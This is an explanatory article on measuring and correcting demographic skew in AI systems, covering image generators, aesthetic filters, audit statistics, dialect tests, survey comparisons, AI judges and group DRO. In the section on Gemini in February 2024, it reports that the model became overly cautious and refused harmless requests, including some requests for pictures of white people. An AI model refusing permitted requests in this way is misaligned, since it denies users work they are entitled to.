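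The generator has only copied the training examples that match the request, so it isn't amplifying, or exaggerating, the skew in its data. Comparing 87% with 70% would wrongly suggest that it is. It would be amplifying if it drew men 95% of the time. If men made up 55% of real doctors, the copying generator would overrepresent men by 32 percentage points relative to the workforce without amplifying its training data.

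A simple comparison in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) suggested that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, amplified the link between gender and occupation by 12.57% on average. Differences between how people write captions and prompts could explain some of this amplification, according to the paper.

### How a few people's taste becomes a filter

Developers also select training pictures by how attractive they look. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model from the non-profit LAION that predicts how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings it learned from:

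| Pictures | Number | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an English-language contest site | 255,530 | Users of the site | 210 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Web pictures in a set called LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Fifty people supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second set. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided how to combine the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste". The predictor learned only average scores, which hid how strongly the contest site's voters had disagreed about some photographs, often unconventional ones.

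About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of these, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a cutoff researchers often use to choose pictures for fine-tuning. Such a strict cutoff can magnify a small difference in taste. Suppose the scores for two kinds of picture follow bell curves with the same spread, but the second kind scores a fifth of a standard deviation lower on average. If half of the first kind pass, so do 42% of the second. If one in 1,900 of the first kind passes, only about one in 4,000 of the second does. Through the cutoff, the raters' opinions of certain pictures help determine what a generator learns from, and so what all its users get.

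Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The pattern for race was less clear. Pictures whose captions mentioned Asian or African people did better than those whose captions mentioned European or Caucasian people, perhaps because most captions for pictures of white people don't mention race.

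Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of the 6,191 from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached even 6. The researchers see this as a sign of a Western standard of taste. But that department's median score was 4.71, close to the 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median (4.29). The predictor seems to score flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects, which would explain much of the gap, though the filter would still remove nearly all the African art.

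Adjusting a picture to raise its score can also change the race of the person in it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with generated pictures of people of different races, paired with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". They then adjusted the random noise each picture was generated from to raise its score from a reward model. With HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences, 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people turned into pictures of White people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, another preference model, and 36.2% for CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text. Pictures of White people almost always still showed a White person after the adjustment.

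These percentages may not apply to commercial products, because the researchers optimised each picture separately, using three fast open generators. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest for negative words such as "dishonest". This looks less like a favourable stereotype of White people than a tendency to treat them as the typical person.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

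Many newer generators first pass the request through a language model, with hidden instructions (a system prompt) for interpreting or expanding it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four others, using 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The generators with a language model produced more skewed pictures on average, for both short and detailed prompts. The two groups also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the language model's effect.

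Removing the system prompt from the same generator is a better test. Without that prompt, the generator's internal representations of neutral requests were less strongly linked to gender, and gendered terms were much rarer when the researchers turned those representations back into words.

The paper also reports that the decoded words and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each indicated a man 75% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time.

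### Guidance strength

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it. The guidance scale, *w*, sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1, the result is the model's prediction given the prompt. Higher values make pictures match the prompt more closely but reduce their variety. The default w is 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, another open generator.

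Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the skew a model already has from the skew that guidance adds. Their formula for the distribution that guidance aims at gives a simple rule if gender is the only thing that affects how well a picture fits the prompt:

odds of a man = odds without prompt × (odds with prompt / odds without prompt)^w

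The effect resembles sharpening in language models, but it also depends on who the model draws without a prompt. The table applies the rule to two made-up occupations.

| Guidance scale | Job with 70% men, if the model draws 50% women without a prompt | Job with 70% men, if it draws 60% women without a prompt | Job with 70% women, if it draws 60% women without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% men | 70% men | 70% women |
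| 2 | 84% men | 89% men | 78% women |
| 4 | 97% men | 99% men | 90% women |

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt's images from the model's usual output without a prompt. If a model draws more women when it has no prompt, being male sets images of a male-majority job further apart from that output, so guidance can make the model draw more men for that job.

Kim and colleagues found signs of this in real models when they compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, each worded four ways. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of cases for jobs that are mostly male in the United States, but in only 39.6% for mostly female jobs. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%. The asymmetry shrank in both models when the researchers shifted the prediction without a prompt towards men, which is good evidence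 for the explanation.

Besides guidance, the number of denoising steps affects bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that using few steps reduced it and using many amplified it.

### What recent audits found

In January 2026, Balestrio tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 on four prompts, generating 400 pictures per prompt with each model, then used software to classify the faces (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026).

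| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The two generators have nearly opposite gender defaults, so a male default isn't inevitable. Both default to white faces, with 96.4% of all 3,200 faces classified as white. The study has no comparison population, but no country with a sizeable non-white minority would match that figure. The label "white" hides some variation, since Gemini's faces for "a person" were more than 1.6 points darker than GPT's on a ten-point skin-tone scale, though Balestrio thinks make-up explains part of the difference.

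*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce data for 20 occupations. Women hold about half the jobs in these occupations on average, but only 23.6% of the pictures showed women. Even for the ten occupations the researchers classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The gap was most striking for scientists, where women make up 48% of the workforce but 1 to 18% of the pictures.

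The average shortfall was 27.1 percentage points for the oldest version, rose to 31.2 for Stable Diffusion XL, and fell to 20.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All four models are now old. Gupta and Brown used a guidance scale of 7.5 throughout, which may account for part of the shortfall. Workforce data can't show how much the models copied from their training pictures.

What generators draw depends partly on the model and the country. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that generators almost always exaggerated male majorities in the US workforce. Flux models exaggerated female majorities more often than they reduced them, while Stable Diffusion models did the opposite. *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in gender bias relative to German labour statistics, but the generators it tested strongly favoured white faces, more so with German prompts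 than with English.

### Who gets an attractive face

Image generators' defaults also affect how attractive people look. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators, using prompts that never mentioned beauty. They had 550 American adults rate a sample of these faces and photographs of real people. On average, the adults rated faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures as more attractive than the real faces, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

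The main prompts named a race or nationality, so the results show how attractively the generators draw each group rather than whom they draw by default. On average, White faces scored highest on three automated measures of attractiveness, and Nigerian faces scored lowest on all three. These measures could favour White faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs. On the main measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.61 standardised units for generated faces and 0.23 for photographs, so bias in the measure can't easily explain the whole gap in generated faces.

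If a generator associates Whiteness with attractive faces, it would probably draw White people more often for "a beautiful person" than for "a person". Alvero and colleagues didn't examine who appears for the first prompt.

Generated faces may also affect how people judge real job candidates. In a simulated hiring task with 570 participants, those who had seen candidates with very attractive AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of a later set of real candidates to an interview, while those who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4% of the same set. The researchers chose the generated faces for their high ratings, so ordinary output might have a smaller effect.

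### Gemini's correction in February 2024

Google tried to prevent narrow defaults when it added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot in early 2024, but users soon found that the correction also applied where it made no sense. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that Gemini also seemed to refuse some requests for pictures of white people.

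Google paused Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people about three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president apologised and gave two main reasons for what had happened, which Engadget quotes in *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" than intended and refused harmless requests.

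A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention race, but the historical context rules out most of the variety that Gemini added. A request for "a doctor" has no such context and doesn't specify a correct mix of people. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for text models. Google's correction treated both kinds of request the same way. Two years later, one of Google's newer generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, again had a narrow default. It drew 1,600 faces for Balestrio's neutral prompts, and the software classified none of them as Black.

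## How the skew is measured

An image generator that draws no Black faces is obviously skewed, even without statistics, but most gaps between populations are smaller. Putting a question in African American English lowers a model's accuracy by about 3 points, and a careless test can miss a gap of that size or show one that doesn't exist.

Auditors can report results by group, compare matched pairs, compare a model's answers with a survey, or ask members of a population to judge the output. Each method has its own typical error, and all four need a standard of comparison, which may have the same skew as the model.

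### Results by group

The simplest method is to calculate a model's accuracy separately for each population. If the true accuracies for two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases an auditor needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (80% power). To tell 80% accuracy from 76%, an auditor needs about 1,680 cases per group (7.85 × 0.3424 / 0.0016). Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number.

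Accuracy gaps are hard to detect when subgroups are small. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, split its test data into 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients. With two groups of 308 and accuracy near 78%, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. The smallest subgroup, uninsured Black patients, had 30 members, and with two groups of that size the gap would have to be about 30 points.

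The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but ten rewordings of one question give an auditor little more information than one wording does. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that the standard error (the usual measure of sampling noise) can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated items. If it triples, an auditor would need nine times as many cases to get the same precision.

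Comparing many groups adds false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, this raises the number of cases needed from 1,680 to about 3,200.

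Summaries such as "the gap between the best and worst group" have a subtler problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling noise pushes them upwards. For the variance between groups, the rule is

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups, and an auditor has 100 cases from each. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy will average about 12 points, even though the model is equally accurate for all ten groups.

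The remedy is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Auditors often estimate uncertainty by redrawing their data at random many times and recalculating, but the redrawing adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. On a standard set of income data, differences between groups looked statistically significant before the correction but not after it. Dropping small groups would also reduce the noise, but those may be the groups the audit was meant to protect.

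An overall score can hide a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else, when the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 almost every time. The larger audit is more misleading because it measures the overall failure rate more precisely, and that rate is 2.1%, well below the limit. To check the subgroup by sampling users at random, the auditor would need 31,200 cases. Only about 312 of those would come from the subgroup, so recruiting its members directly would take far fewer cases.

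An auditor who can't find enough people in a group should report the result as "unresolved". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing group sizes, confidence intervals and the smallest gap the test could have detected. In its simulations, a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the subgroup and about 95% with 120. For groups that stay too small, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses.

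Even a large, precisely measured gap between groups may not come from the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, whoever asks. If two-thirds of one group's questions are easy and 53% of another's are, the model will score 80% for the first group and 76% for the second. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights the cases so that the groups have the same mix of questions. But if one group's questions are hard for the model only because the training data contained little about that group's country, reweighting removes the bias the auditor is looking for.

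### Matched pairs

A matched pair avoids the problem of different questions, because both inputs have the same content and differ only in a marker such as dialect. It also needs fewer cases. Let *b* be the share of pairs that the model gets right in the standard version and wrong in the dialect version, and *c* the share for which the reverse is true. The gap in accuracy is b − c, and the number of pairs needed is

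n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Pairs in which the model gets both versions right or both wrong don't count toward *b* or *c*, so they add no noise. The table compares the two designs when accuracy in standard English is 80% and 3% of answers change from wrong in standard English to right in the dialect.

| Gap | Separate groups: cases in each | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,510 | 1,560 |
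| 4 points | 1,680 | 480 |
| 10 points | 290 | 120 |

If a model's two answers were unrelated, the second formula would give the same result as the first. Pairing helps because a model that can answer a question in one dialect can usually answer it in another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends comparing two models by calculating the difference on each question before averaging.

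This method goes wrong when the two versions differ in something besides the marker, and that depends on who or what produced them.

The cheapest way to get test questions in a dialect is to rewrite them with software. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that Pan and colleagues used for this. It has 189 grammar rules for 50 English dialects, taken from eWAVE, a catalogue of dialect features compiled by linguists. The program works out the grammar of a standard English sentence, then applies each rule with a probability of 100% if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 30% if it is rare, and 60% if it is in between. One rule for Singaporean English would turn "The boy was scolded by his mother" into "The boy give his mother scold."

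To check the rules, 72 speakers of ten dialects marked mistakes in about 19,000 sentence pairs. The published accuracy figures cover 92 of the rules, and 74 of those were right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower for whole questions, because one question can involve several rules, any of which can fail. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. Only one speaker of urban African American English took part, so the checks provide little evidence about the dialect that researchers have tested most.

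Such mistakes can inflate a gap. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 6.4 points lower on the software's Indian English than on the original questions, but only 4.9 points lower after Indian speakers had corrected the rewrites, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the software. Ziems and colleagues therefore treat results on synthetic dialect as a lower bound on a model's performance. That bound may not always hold, because the software also leaves out dialect features that could confuse a model.

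Multi-VALUE has no rules for vocabulary. It would never produce "severally" or "rub minds", so a test built with it can't detect the bias in the Lagos memo. Its rules describe grammar that linguists recorded in interviews, and people may not type that way when they ask a factual question.

*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) used language models to make the changes instead, following rules for vocabulary, spelling and grammar that native speakers had checked. Speakers of six national varieties preferred the results about 99% of the time to those of a 2025 method in which a model applied eWAVE's grammar rules. The older method had given one Irish speaker the word "thou", which Irish annotators called archaic.

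When people rewrite existing text to create a pair, at least one version is authentic. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The rewritten versions may lose a joke or a change of tone. The original tweets may also be unusually rich in dialect features, because the researchers who assembled them kept only those that a statistical model had attributed to the dialect with 99.9% confidence.

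The method, known as the matched guise, began with sociolinguists playing people recordings in different dialects or languages and asking them to rate the speakers. In the classic version, one person records both, which keeps the voice constant but requires that person to sound natural in each. Recordings by different speakers are more authentic, but their voices and microphones differ. Having everyone read the same script captures accent but loses each dialect's grammar and vocabulary, while letting people speak freely means the content no longer matches.

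Recordings of real speakers are the best choice for testing accents. For written dialect, text rewritten by people is more realistic than text converted by software. Software is most useful for finding which grammatical feature causes a model's errors, because an auditor can switch the rules on one at a time.

### Comparison with surveys

To measure skew in opinions, researchers ask a model survey questions and measure how close its answers are to those of real people. Pairs that differ in dialect don't help here, because opinion questions have no correct answer.

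The most informative test of this method comes from *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), which used four World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. It sorted respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models then answered the questions as members of each group.

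To compare two sets of answers on a scale with K options, the researchers calculated

distance = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ |P_k − Q_k|

P_k and Q_k are the shares of people in each set who chose option *k* or a lower one, and the sum runs over every option except the last. If everyone moved one step along a four-option scale, the distance would be one-third. They then calculated three scores, each from 0 to 1:

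- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and that group's real answers.
- **Adaptability** compares how far apart the groups are in the model's answers and in the survey. Halving the real differences and doubling them both score 0.5.
- **Structure** measures whether the same groups are similar. The researchers list the distance between every pair of groups, once for the survey and once for the model, and calculate the rank correlation between the lists. A negative correlation counts as zero.

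The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The paper illustrates this with three made-up models of a population with three groups, whose average opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. All three models reproduce the population's pooled answers exactly.

| Made-up model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
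| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps two of the groups | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Real models had much the same problem. The researchers tested 164 combinations of model version, question and way of answering. Median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations.

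They also scored a prediction that gives every group the average answer of all the groups. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and models beat it in only 7 of the 164 combinations. It does well because most groups' answers are not far from the average. But it treats all groups as identical, so it scores zero on adaptability and structure.

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the prediction uses the real survey average and the models had to estimate it. It still shows that an accuracy of 0.83 is no evidence that a model can predict how groups differ.

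More variation between groups did not mean better results either. Nine of the 52 combinations that used unmodified models exaggerated the differences between groups, and only one of the nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. The models changed their answers in response to the demographic details, but for the wrong groups.

Noise probably accounts for some of the low structure scores. The survey had 26,981 respondents, or about 39 per group, so its distances between groups are imprecise. Splitting each group's respondents in half and comparing the two halves would show how high a perfect model could score. Noise can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall for religious attendance, which requires a structure score of at least 0.38.

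Older opinion-matching scores, like the accuracy score here, mostly measure the distance between a model's answers and a group's, so a high score may mean only that the model's answers are near the middle of the scale. Rankings of the groups a model "represents best" are also doubtful. In the 2025 study that da Silva and colleagues built on, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error. The best-represented groups were largely those whose opinions happened to be close to the answers the model gives for everybody. The comparison of reward models with 60 American groups has the same weakness. A low score still indicates a problem, but a high score needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores demographics.

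A model can give consistent answers without being accurate. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices stabilised after a few repetitions, but Llama models of different sizes had the same top five less than 13% of the time, so they can't all be right about travellers.

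### Judgment by members of the population

Surveys cover opinions but not whether a memo reads well in Lagos. To find that out, an auditor has to decide whose judgment there should count, and then ask those people.

Ziems and colleagues recruited crowdworkers who said they spoke a dialect, then asked them whether about nine sentences from linguistics journals were grammatical. Only people whose answers matched the published descriptions could take part. This excludes people who don't speak the dialect, but also real speakers whose English differs from those descriptions. Oh and colleagues looked for linguists who specialised in each dialect and, where they found none, hired three people from different backgrounds. The three Nigerians they hired were Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa.

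Three raters are too few to represent a country's disagreements. If 30% of a population objects to a reply, there is a 34% chance that none of three randomly chosen raters will. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used three native raters per item to test how models answer questions about pictures in six Asian countries. They combined the raters' labels by majority vote but kept the individual labels, so other researchers can see where the raters disagreed.

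The study's most useful feature was that raters judged separately whether each reply was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. Advice to give a clock as a present, for example, is physically harmless, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral". A single rating would have forced raters to decide whether safety or cultural appropriateness mattered more.

What people accept can also differ from what they prefer. Oh and colleagues wrote two versions of a chatbot's replies in each variety. One used speakers' own grammar, and the other used only the features that native annotators considered suitable for a chatbot. The annotators ruled out up to 90% of eWAVE's grammatical features, including some they considered common in their own speech. Speakers preferred the version limited to suitable features in 80.65% of pairs and the other version in 4.23%.

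The averages hide a difference between countries. Irish speakers chose the restrained version 99% of the time, but Indian speakers did so only 53% of the time and mostly had no preference in the remaining pairs. These figures are rough because each variety had only three raters.

An auditor who asks "Is this correct in your English?" may therefore get a different result from one who asks "Which reply would you rather receive?" All the colleagues in Lagos might accept "severally" while most prefer "several times". A chatbot that writes "several times" would then match most people's preference, but marking "severally" as an error would still be wrong. The first question is suited to testing graders and proofreading tools, and the second to testing chatbots' own prose.

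### When the yardstick has the same skew

A test is circular if the standard under examination also determines the score. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a result. Han trained a model on synthetic text in five Korean dialects and measured how much of the benefit of real dialect data it had gained. When measured by counting known dialect words in the model's output, the synthetic data gave 92% of the benefit for the amount of dialect and 119% for matching the right region, where it appeared to outperform real data.

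Han listed every form that the program generating the synthetic text could produce and deleted those forms from the scorer's word list. This left no forms for any of the five regions, so the score had measured only whether the model had learned the program's vocabulary.

Han also compared two other models, each trained on 8,600 synthetic examples. The program could use all its dialect words for the first model, but Han withheld a fifth of them for the second. On the withheld words alone, the first model gained 91.8% of the benefit of real data and the second only 8.1%. The second model did slightly better on three measures that did not use the word list, such as how well a model understood dialect sentences. Each result comes from a single training run and no human judged the output, but a difference of 84 points is hard to explain by chance.

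Auditors can use the deletion test whenever they can list what both sides contain. It applies to Multi-VALUE, which researchers use both to make training data and to test the models trained on it. Training RoBERTa, another old model, on synthetic Indian English raised its score by 4.2 points on synthetic questions but by 2.8 points on questions that speakers had corrected.

AI judges, language models that score other models' outputs, are harder to examine because nobody can list what they have learned. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research in which such judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data, and other research suggesting that they favour text they can easily predict. Dialect text is harder for models to predict, so a judge may mark it down for the same reason that the model under test avoids it.

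The usual safeguard is to check that a judge agrees with people, but people can have the same bias. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions rewritten by native speakers. Six models rated 145 pairs without being told who wrote each email, and 1,536 native speakers each rated one email. The table shows how much lower the learners' emails scored on a five-point scale.

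| Quality | Native speakers | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, clear and precise | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Intelligent, competent and educated | 0.57 | 0.62 |

All six models rated the learners lower on fluency, intelligence and warmth. The lower fluency score may be fair, but the lower intelligence score is hard to justify because the content was the same. An auditor who compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of the native speakers would have been reassured to find that they agreed.

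Orita and colleagues' design is a good way to check a judge before trusting it. An auditor can give the judge matched pairs that are equally good by construction and see whether its scores change with the dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) similarly measures a judge's consistency across dialects separately from its agreement with people.

If the scores do change, the auditor needs to know the judge's error rates for each population. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time for both groups, and the judge catches 90% of these failures. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of good replies in standard English and 15% of good replies in the dialect, it will report failure rates of 13.5% and 22.5%, a gap of 9 points where none exists. The auditor could detect and correct this error by having members of each population label a sample of the replies.

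To check an answer key, an auditor can have people from several populations answer the questions without seeing the key. If its mistakes are random, every group should disagree with it about equally, but if most of the disagreement comes from one country, the key probably assumes a different country. To check a survey, the auditor can repeat the comparison with a survey that local researchers designed. The choice of categories matters too. Da Silva and colleagues' groups don't distinguish regions, ethnic groups or languages within a country, so their structure score can't show whether a model confuses those.

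*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more general check that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. This catches faulty statistics but not circularity, because a judge that always marks down Nigerian English would mark down both samples equally and pass.

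## How the skew is corrected

The grader's single deduction for "gotten" is wrong for every essay, and most wrong for the minority's. The grader's developers could help the minority in two ways. They could keep a single deduction but choose it so that neither group does worse than the other, or they could give the grader a group-conditional standard, which changes with the population an essay comes from.

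| Aim | Deduction | Squared error for the 80% | Squared error for the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Lowest error for the worst-off group | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Group-conditional standard | 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The compromise deduction of 5 helps the minority, but it raises the majority's error from 4 to 25 and still matches no school's rule. The group-conditional standard is better for everyone, as long as the grader knows which kind of school each essay came from.

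### More data, or different shares

The most direct remedy is to collect examples from the people a model serves badly. Swain and colleagues fine-tuned speech recognisers on 40 hours of conversation in a wide range of English accents. The largest version of Whisper started with an average word error rate of 58.3% across 26 accent groups, and ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 26.7%. This improvement took very little data compared with the 680,000 hours of audio OpenAI had used to train Whisper.

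Accent may not explain all of the improvement. Before fine-tuning, the error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 114 percentage points, so the worst rate must have been above 100%. That happens only when a system inserts many words nobody said, and training on any casual conversation might have fixed that. Fine-tuning on the same amount of conversation in mainstream accents would show how much the accents mattered.

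Developers who can't collect more data can resample what they have, by repeating the minority's examples or dropping some of the majority's. But equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal accuracy. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained multilingual speech recognisers on sets of six languages, with one hour of speech per language. In one set, a model got 26% of characters wrong on average but 90% in Japanese.

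Equal shares may still have helped. For two of the sets, the researchers also trained on all the speech they had. There was more of it, but it was unevenly divided among the languages. The worst-performing language did worse with all the data in all four comparisons. The error rate for Cantonese, for example, was 67% with all the data and 49% with one hour per language. More data would normally lower the error rate, so the uneven shares probably caused the increase.

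In the experiments on subgroup balance, some groups gained almost nothing from a larger share of the data, so testing a small sample is worthwhile before paying for a large one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the loss instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the model θ that achieves

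min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm. Every group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. Groups with high losses gain influence until the others are doing equally badly.

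For the grader, the weights should settle at one half each, which gives the deduction of 5. With cross-entropy, the model would give each answer a probability of 50%. The penalty would then be 0.69 for both groups, compared with 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority under ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a misleading clue works for most examples. In one task, a model had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond celebrities were men, so the model could do well by treating men as dark-haired.

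| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

The group DRO results in the table depend on stopping the training early. With the usual settings, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on the hair task, at 41.1%. A large network can memorise all its training photographs, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost no difference between groups for the group weights to correct. Like early stopping, strong penalties on large parameters prevented this for the two image tasks.

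Hair colour has one right answer, so a model that stops using the misleading clue can in principle classify everyone correctly. Because the schools' rules about "gotten" conflict, group DRO can at most spread the error among the schools.

Group DRO also assumes that a high loss means the model serves a group badly. Suppose the minority's schools deduct 10 marks on average, but individual teachers vary with a standard deviation of 6. This variation adds 36 to the minority's squared error whatever the grader deducts. Group DRO compensates for it by moving the worst-group deduction from 5 to 6.8, which increases the majority's error.

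Bartelds and colleagues found this problem in practice. The loss in their speech recognisers grows with the length of a recording, and the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight although it was among the languages the models recognised best. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

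The researchers' own version compares the groups on equal amounts of audio and changes the exponent to η · L_g / (q_g + α), where q_g is the group's current weight and α is a constant, so a group gains weight more slowly the more it already has. This lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings, by up to 47%, but the models still got between 18% and 72% of the characters wrong in the worst languages. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the researchers chose which saved copy of each of its models to test by results on the worst language, but chose the copies of the ordinary models by overall loss.

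Results for accents are mixed. Swain and colleagues got a higher average error rate from group DRO alone than from ordinary fine-tuning in all five sizes of Whisper (33.3% against 26.7% for the largest), but a lower one in both sizes of Seamless-M4T. Adding the ordinary loss and two other fairness terms to group DRO beat ordinary fine-tuning on average in all seven models. However, this mixture widened the gap between the best and worst accents in four of the five Whisper models (from 30.1 to 30.8 points for the largest).

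Group DRO is also used for language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a small test, a version of it raised the success rate on the worst-performing group of maths problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. These groups were sets of problems, so the result may not carry over to groups of people.

### Modelling the annotators

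Reweighting can't restore a view that majority vote has removed from the labels. Soft labels record how annotators split, but not who was on which side. On HateXplain, they made the classifier less overconfident but no more accurate.

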